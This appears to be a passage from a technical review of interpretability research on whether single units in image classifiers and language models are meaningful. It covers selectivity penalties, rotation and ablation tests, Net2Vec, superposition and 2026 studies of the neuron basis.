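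The stronger evidence comes from the selectivity penalty. Ranadive and colleagues applied it to the first three groups of layers with α at −20, far stronger than the values that Leavitt and Morcos had found safe, and varied when it began and ended:

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start of training onwards | Clearly lower accuracy, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From the start, but only for four epochs | Accuracy recovered by about epoch 20 |
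| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | Accuracy close to that of an ordinary network |

A penalty on class selectivity thus permanently impaired a network when applied from the start of training, but a network could tolerate it after a single epoch of normal training. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units are critical early in training and that those found in trained networks are mostly left over from this phase. Rewarding selectivity during the first few epochs also reduced accuracy.

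The state of the network when the penalty begins must matter, because the penalty's size relative to the cross-entropy doesn't explain why it does more harm at the start of training. A classifier that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. If mean selectivity were 0.3, the penalty would add another 6, so much of training would go into reducing selectivity. By epoch 5 the cross-entropy is much lower, which makes the same penalty relatively larger, yet introducing it then did little harm.

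The recovery after four epochs complicates the idea of a critical first epoch, because that network also spent its first epoch under the strong penalty and caught up once the penalty ended. All the networks that did well despite the strong penalty had some training without it, but not necessarily at the beginning.

It is still unclear why early selectivity helps. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represent images in similar ways during the first epochs, when the network behaves almost like a single linear layer. They speculate that late layers initially use class-selective features from early layers as a crude shortcut. In the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34, however, selectivity rose early in only the last two groups of layers, yet applying the strong penalty from the start of training still did harm. The early peak in the first layers may therefore not explain why early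 selectivity helps.

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good performance. The claim that it is not necessary still holds for trained networks, and Ranadive and colleagues extended it to a larger network and a harder data set. The claim needs qualifying for training, because strongly suppressing selectivity from the start can prevent a network from learning well. Networks may need only a little selectivity, however, because Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the start, and it did little harm at moderate strengths. In ResNet-50, an α of −1 from the start made hardly any difference, while −5 reduced accuracy.

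The second half, that selectivity is not sufficient, means only that having more of it does not guarantee good performance. Both studies support that.

### The argument against relying on single units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, used these results in a broader criticism of how researchers study networks. They argue that pictures and descriptions of single units appeal to researchers because they are easy to grasp, which makes it tempting not to test them. A picture of what a unit detects can encourage researchers to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

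Even the first assumption can fail. In an example from Ferenc Huszár, a unit responds to images of random noise, which look like television static. Activation maximisation might produce a plain grey square for that unit, which looks nothing like those images.

Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They start from the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague to test. Their improved version predicts that ablating units selective for a feature, such as curves, will reduce accuracy on images with that feature, such as round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. A competing hypothesis is that the network relies more on combinations of units, in which case ablating a combination that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than ablating single units. They praise *GAN Dissection* for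 testing this kind of causal claim.

This proposed test uses ablation, so it would show what a trained network uses, not what it had to learn. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that limit elsewhere in the same work. The test also concerns features, whereas their evidence concerns classes. They nevertheless conclude from that evidence that examining class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring". Facebook AI went further in its summary, arguing that if networks without cat neurons can recognise cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

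That conclusion doesn't follow for a network that has cat neurons. Training a network under a penalty shows that another solution exists, but an ordinary network may not use it. The penalty experiments are more relevant to general theories, and they are strong evidence against any theory in which image classification requires highly class-selective units.

### Whether the penalty spares other kinds of selective unit

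Another reply is that the penalty targets selectivity for classes and could leave units selective for parts, textures and objects untouched. Leavitt and Morcos accept that selectivity for edge orientation matters.

*Curve Detectors* describes units that a network could still learn under such a penalty. The units are in InceptionV1, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and each responds to curves at a particular orientation, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of these units. The images that activated it most reliably showed curves. Simple drawings of curves also activated the unit, by up to 24 standard deviations above its average, which suggests that it was not a clock detector, although many of the most activating images were of clocks.

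A curve unit, like an edge detector, could have a low class selectivity index. The reply is weaker for units that detect objects and parts found in only some classes. If a wheel unit were equally active for 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes and silent for the rest, its index would be 0.83, and the penalty would strongly discourage it. An index of 0.12, the average in the more heavily penalised ResNet18, corresponds to a unit that is equally active for about 157 of the 200 classes and silent for the rest. Real units respond less cleanly, and an average can hide a few very selective ones. Still, the penalty probably suppressed many sharply tuned units for objects and parts as well. Measuring concept alignment in the penalised networks would show whether it did, but Leavitt and Morcos measured only class selectivity.

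*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical assessment of this research, accepts that networks can perform well without selectivity. It argues that to represent a concept, a unit must be active when the concept is present and must play the concept's role in the network's answers. It predicts that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably do little harm to the network's recognition of airplanes. The ski resort experiment by Bau and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, since removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise that class.

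### Later tests in other networks

Researchers have since asked a similar question about language models, usually in terms of monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one concept. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) proposes suppressing such neurons during training, much as Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity. Its method detects a monosemantic neuron by how far the neuron's activity on a new input differs from its average so far. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applies the idea to already trained models.

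Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the evidence for this approach, some of which came from comparing models of different sizes. In their comparison, the two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than the medium one, but the still larger GPT-Neo was less so. They then followed single models through training on human preferences and found that monosemanticity rose in the earlier layers. Adding a penalty on correlated activity improved the results of this training. But low correlation is only a rough stand-in for monosemanticity, because uncorrelated neurons can each respond to several concepts.

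Increasing selectivity does not always reduce performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) made small networks more monosemantic with no loss of performance by steering training toward a different, equally good solution. This worked when each input contained only a few features. A review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), treats whether to encourage or inhibit monosemanticity as an open question.

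Training can also concentrate causal influence in a group of units without making the individual units more selective for classes. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) found this in vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a penalty that encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights. To measure a group's influence, it copied the activity of the 16 units most active for a class into the network while the network processed an image of another class, and compared the effect on the network's scores with that of copying 16 random units.

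In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) suggest why selective units develop. They trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a number from inputs that fell into 25 clusters, with a different rule for each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels. In a network with ReLU units, about 16% of the active units specialised in one cluster, and two-thirds of these got more than half of their total squared activity from that cluster. With ReGLU units, which multiply two signals together, the figures were 44% and 96%. Randomly oriented weights produced essentially no specialised units.

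Specialisation let the networks learn from fewer examples. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the number of examples the networks need grows much more slowly with the number of clusters than for methods that use one small set of features for all clusters. The networks were not image classifiers, and they were compared with other learning methods, not with the same networks under a selectivity penalty. Selective units may help a network learn from fewer examples even when it could eventually reach the same accuracy without them.

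## Whether single units are special directions

A layer's units are one set of axes for describing its activity, but any other full set of perpendicular axes would describe the same activity without losing information. Ablating a unit shows whether the network uses that unit's direction, but a random mixture of units might matter just as much. If so, there would be little reason to study units instead of mixtures.

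### Random directions that look like units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that units have no special status. They started from the usual way of finding out what a unit detects, which is to look at the images that activate it most. In mathematical terms, these are the held-out images x with the highest value of

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here φ(x) is the list of the layer's activities for image x, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 for unit i and a 0 for every other unit. The researchers then replaced eᵢ with a random list of weights, v, and selected the images with the highest weighted sum of all the activities.

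The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for units. In a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information in a network's upper layers lies in the space of activities as a whole, and that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

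This evidence came from looking at rows of images, without a score or independent raters. The top images for almost any direction can also be expected to look alike, because images of the same class tend to have similar activities in a late layer. Whichever class lies farthest along a direction will therefore supply most of its top images. Several of the MNIST rows, for both units and random directions, consist mainly of 2s or 5s. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that top images do not explain how a direction behaves for other inputs.

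### Rotating a layer's axes

In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with their concept alignment score, which uses the whole data set instead of only the top images. Replacing the units with random axes should leave the number of matches to human concepts about the same if most directions match such concepts, but reduce it if training lines concepts up with units.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) applied a random rotation Q to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. The rotation turns the activities r at each position into 256 new values, s = Qr. The paper then scored each new axis as if it were a unit and counted the distinct concepts matched by at least one axis. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units.

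They also rotated the layer gradually, using a matrix Qᵅ that leaves the axes unchanged when α is 0 and rotates them fully when α is 1. The number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased.

The rotation removes no information, because the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, recovers the original activities exactly. A network that applies Qᵀ before its next layer gives the same answers as the original network. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activities without this correction. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activities and 51.7% with rotated ones.

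A layer with two units shows how a concept match can disappear while the information remains. Suppose unit A responds to beds and unit B to waterfalls, and the new axes are 0.6A + 0.8B and −0.8A + 0.6B:

| Photograph | Units (A, B) | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | (10, 0) | (6, −8) |
| Waterfall | (0, 10) | (8, 6) |

The first new axis is high for both photographs, so it no longer singles out either concept. The second is still positive only for the waterfall. But in a layer of 256 units, each random axis mixes all of them, with a typical weight of about 1/16, and far fewer axes still match a concept.

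The longer study repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places and on ImageNet, and the number of matches fell in both networks. It also compared the best unit for each concept with the best rotated axis, and the unit usually had the higher IoU. For the concept of heads, the rotated axis had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than the unit's. This is a likely reason Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at top images, saw no difference.

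ReLU can lead training to favour the unit axes because it replaces negative values with zero separately for each unit, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). On the rotated axes above, the same point is (1, −3), which ReLU turns into (1, 0), or (0.6, 0.8) in the original units. In a layer without such an operation, training could produce any rotated version of the weights and undo the rotation in the next layer, so there would be no particular reason for concepts to line up with units.

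Batch normalisation seems to weaken the alignment. Adding it to AlexNet significantly reduced the number of interpretable units, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. The researchers suspect that rescaling the activities makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. The convolutional networks that DeepMind ablated used batch normalisation, so if the researchers are right, units were less special in those networks than in the original AlexNet.

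### Ablating random directions

A rotated axis may match fewer concepts and still matter as much to the network's answers. In their 2018 reply to the DeepMind paper, Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the damage from ablating units with the damage from ablating random directions. (DeepMind's earlier tests with random noise had compared different networks, not units with other directions in the same network.)

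The procedure has four steps:

1. Rotate the layer's activities: s = Qr.
2. Set one of the new coordinates, sⱼ, to zero.
3. Rotate back with Qᵀ, which gives altered activities for the original units.
4. Pass these to the next layer and measure accuracy for each class.

If q is the direction of the chosen axis, the whole procedure amounts to

r′ = r − (q · r) q

Ablating a direction q removes the part of the activity that lies along q and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. When q is the axis of a single unit, this is ordinary unit ablation.

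In the two-unit example, suppose the next layer recognises a bedroom if A is above 3 and a waterfall if B is above 3. Ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) removes 6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the bed photograph's activities and 8 × (0.6, 0.8) from the waterfall's:

| Ablated direction | Bed photograph (A, B) | Waterfall photograph (A, B) | Scenes still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | Both |
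| Unit A | (0, 0) | (0, 10) | Waterfall only |
| 0.6A + 0.8B | (6.4, −4.8) | (−4.8, 3.6) | Both |

Ablating unit A removes all 10 points of activity from the bed signal. Ablating the mixed direction also removes 10 points in total, 3.6 from the bed signal and 6.4 from the waterfall signal, but neither scene loses enough for the network to stop recognizing it. With 256 units, ablating a random direction removes on average only 1/256 of each unit's own activity and changes the others slightly.

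Zhou and colleagues ran the test on the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18, with as many random directions as units. In both networks, ablating units caused larger max class accuracy drops than ablating random directions. Ablating units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the gap was so small that the researchers magnified the scale of those plots 1,000 times to show it. ResNet18 uses batch normalisation, so any effect of that method on the alignment of units did not remove the difference between units and random directions.

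The comparison with random directions also strengthens the earlier evidence about single classes. Chance inflates the worst-class drop for random directions too, so it can't easily explain why the drop is larger for units, unless ablating units also changes the network's answers for many more images.

One weakness of comparing units with random directions is that some units are much more active than others, while random directions vary less because each mixes strong and weak units. Rotation preserves the total squared activity, so the two sets are equally active only on average. The most damaging units might therefore stand out partly because they are the most active. Comparing units and directions with equal activity would separate this effect from specialisation.

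Rotating back can also produce negative activities, such as the −4.8 in the example, which a ReLU unit never outputs. If these values disturbed later layers, they would make random directions look more important, so they can't explain the result.

### Combinations chosen to match a concept

Random directions are a weak baseline because they aren't chosen to represent anything. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single filter for each concept with a combination of filters learned for that concept. It mainly used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with images and labels from the Broden dataset.

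In the first task, the combination had to mark the pixels that belong to a concept. For each filter k, the researchers recorded whether its activity Aₖ at each position exceeded the threshold Tₖ from *Network Dissection*. They then learned one weight per filter and predicted

M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The term in square brackets is 1 where the filter's activity is above its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the method marks the concept wherever that value is above ½, that is, where the sum is positive. The second task used a weighted sum of each filter's average activity to predict whether an image contained the concept.

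Both tasks used separate images for learning and testing. This matters because a single filter is just a combination with one nonzero weight, so on the training images a well-fitted combination should almost never do worse. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best filter on new images:

| AlexNet layer | Marking the concept's pixels | Detecting the concept in an image |
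|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

For some colours, combinations of filters did up to four times as well as the best single filter. Most of the failures involved very small objects or concepts with few training images, for which the weights overfitted. On the pixel task, combinations improved results by a factor of two to four in networks trained with class labels, and five to six in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi take the larger improvement as a sign that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters.

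To find out how many filters a concept needs, they kept only those with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. In the fifth layer, which has 256 filters, performance on the pixel task peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present took about 50 filters for most categories, but only about 15 for scenes. Adding more filters lowered performance on parts and materials, probably because the weights became harder to learn, so more than 8 filters may carry useful information about these concepts.

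A filter could also serve several concepts. These concepts can be related, as with a fifth-layer filter that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15% of first-layer filters were the best single filter for at least 20 concepts on the pixel task. Some of this sharing was unavoidable, since there were 682 concepts and fewer than a tenth as many filters in that layer.

Single filters missed many examples of the concepts they matched best. For "dog" and "train", the best filter often scored zero on an image that contained the object, usually because its activation never exceeded the threshold. The scores in *Network Dissection* add up pixels across all images, so a filter can score well overall while missing the concept in many of them.

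These results are consistent with the rotation test, because units can be better than random directions and still be worse than directions chosen for a concept. In the fifth layer, filters that matched a concept better on their own tended to get larger positive weights in the combination, and the correlation was significant for 82% of concepts. A useful direction thus often gives more weight to several well-matched units, whereas a random direction does not favor them. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for class-selective directions and found that the best rotated axes were always more selective than the units.

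*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* makes a stronger case against favoring single units in AlexNet. It compares them with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Explanations based on principal components were easier to understand and reflected the network's function more completely. These directions weren't chosen to match particular concepts, so fitting weights to labels can't explain the result.

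Net2Vec shows which combinations of units an outside observer can use to find a concept, but not which ones the network uses. The experiments with linear probes had already shown that the two can differ. Fong and Vedaldi did not test whether the network uses a learned concept direction, which they could have done by ablating it and comparing the damage with that from ablating the best single unit.

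### More features than units

Fong and Vedaldi also argued for combinations of filters because a network may need to represent far more concepts than a layer has filters. Superposition is one proposed way to do this. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, it occurs when a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in nearly perpendicular directions. It depends on the features being sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

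For example, suppose a layer with 100 units has to represent 500 features. Each feature activates its own set of 10 units, with an activity of 1 in each. Two randomly chosen sets share one unit on average, so their directions have a cosine of about 0.1 (0 is perpendicular). The next layer detects a feature when the activities of its 10 units add up to more than 5. A feature that is present adds 10 to its own sum and usually only about 1 to another feature's. But if 20 other features were present at once, an absent feature's units would add up to about 20, and the next layer would wrongly detect it.

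Ablating one unit in this layer lowers a feature's sum from 10 to 9, which is still well above 5. Each unit also takes part in 50 features (500 × 10 / 100), which may have nothing in common. Superposition can therefore produce both weak effects from ablating single units and units with mixed roles, called polysemantic units.

Neither result proves superposition. Ablating a single unit also has little effect when other units duplicate it, and units can have mixed roles even when there are no more features than units. In the two-unit example, if a network stored beds along 0.6A + 0.8B and waterfalls along −0.8A + 0.6B, both units would help represent both concepts, although the directions are exactly perpendicular. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists perpendicular features that are not aligned with neurons as one alternative to superposition.

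Zhou and colleagues found that ablating a unit in the late layers of their AlexNet and ResNet18 did more damage to single classes than ablating a random direction. The damage would have been about the same if those layers stored features in random directions, so they can't have stored class information that way. They could still have stored some features in superposition, in directions weighted towards certain units.

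Another way to test superposition is to widen a layer, since features that share units should separate when more units are available. The longer version of *Network Dissection* removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in the fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Units in the wider layer matched many more concepts, although accuracy was about 0.5% lower than in the standard network. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of concepts. This fits superposition, but it also fits a simpler account in which small layers learn broad concepts and larger layers divide them into finer ones.

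### The return to single neurons in 2026

Superposition led many researchers to study learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, instead of units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this change rested partly on misread evidence from an image classifier. Cammarata, who helped identify the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

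The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. He also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had believed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the dog neurons' combined activity.

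He thinks the late layers of InceptionV1 were confusing because of problems with its architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, but after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific kinds. This supports the simpler explanation of the wider AlexNet.

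The number of roles a neuron has depends on what counts as one concept. In the cat-and-car case, a neuron that detects a V shape has one role if the list of concepts includes V shapes and two if it includes only cats and cars. The experiments by Szegedy and colleagues also show that a direction can look meaningful without being special, so the number of interpretable neurons is most informative when compared with the number of interpretable random directions.

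Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His objection concerns how much researchers have explained so far, not whether neurons are the right parts to explain.

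Most of the other evidence from 2026 concerns language models, where "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the MLP blocks, small fully connected networks that alternate with attention layers. A neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on how broadly one defines a job.

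In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MLP blocks of another Qwen model to zero at each step, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. This differs from ablating a fixed set of units because the neurons that stay on change with the input, and a neuron that is off for one word may be essential for the next. The result still suggests that neurons are a special set of axes, since a random rotation would turn a few strong activations into many moderate ones and leave fewer that could safely be removed.

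The team also used an ablation test that checks both a neuron's importance and a written description of it. They removed the neuron's activity, replaced it with the activity a model predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, the replacement repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions in full may still involve a very large number of parts.

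In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoder features are a harder comparison for neurons than random directions, because the autoencoder's training explicitly encourages sparsity.

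In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. A description based only on what activates the neuron would miss this.

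Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to study how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, yet those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore have an understandable role even if ablating it alone has little effect, because other neurons may contribute enough for the model to still get the fact right.

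Combinations kept an advantage in detecting concepts, much as they had in Net2Vec. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.
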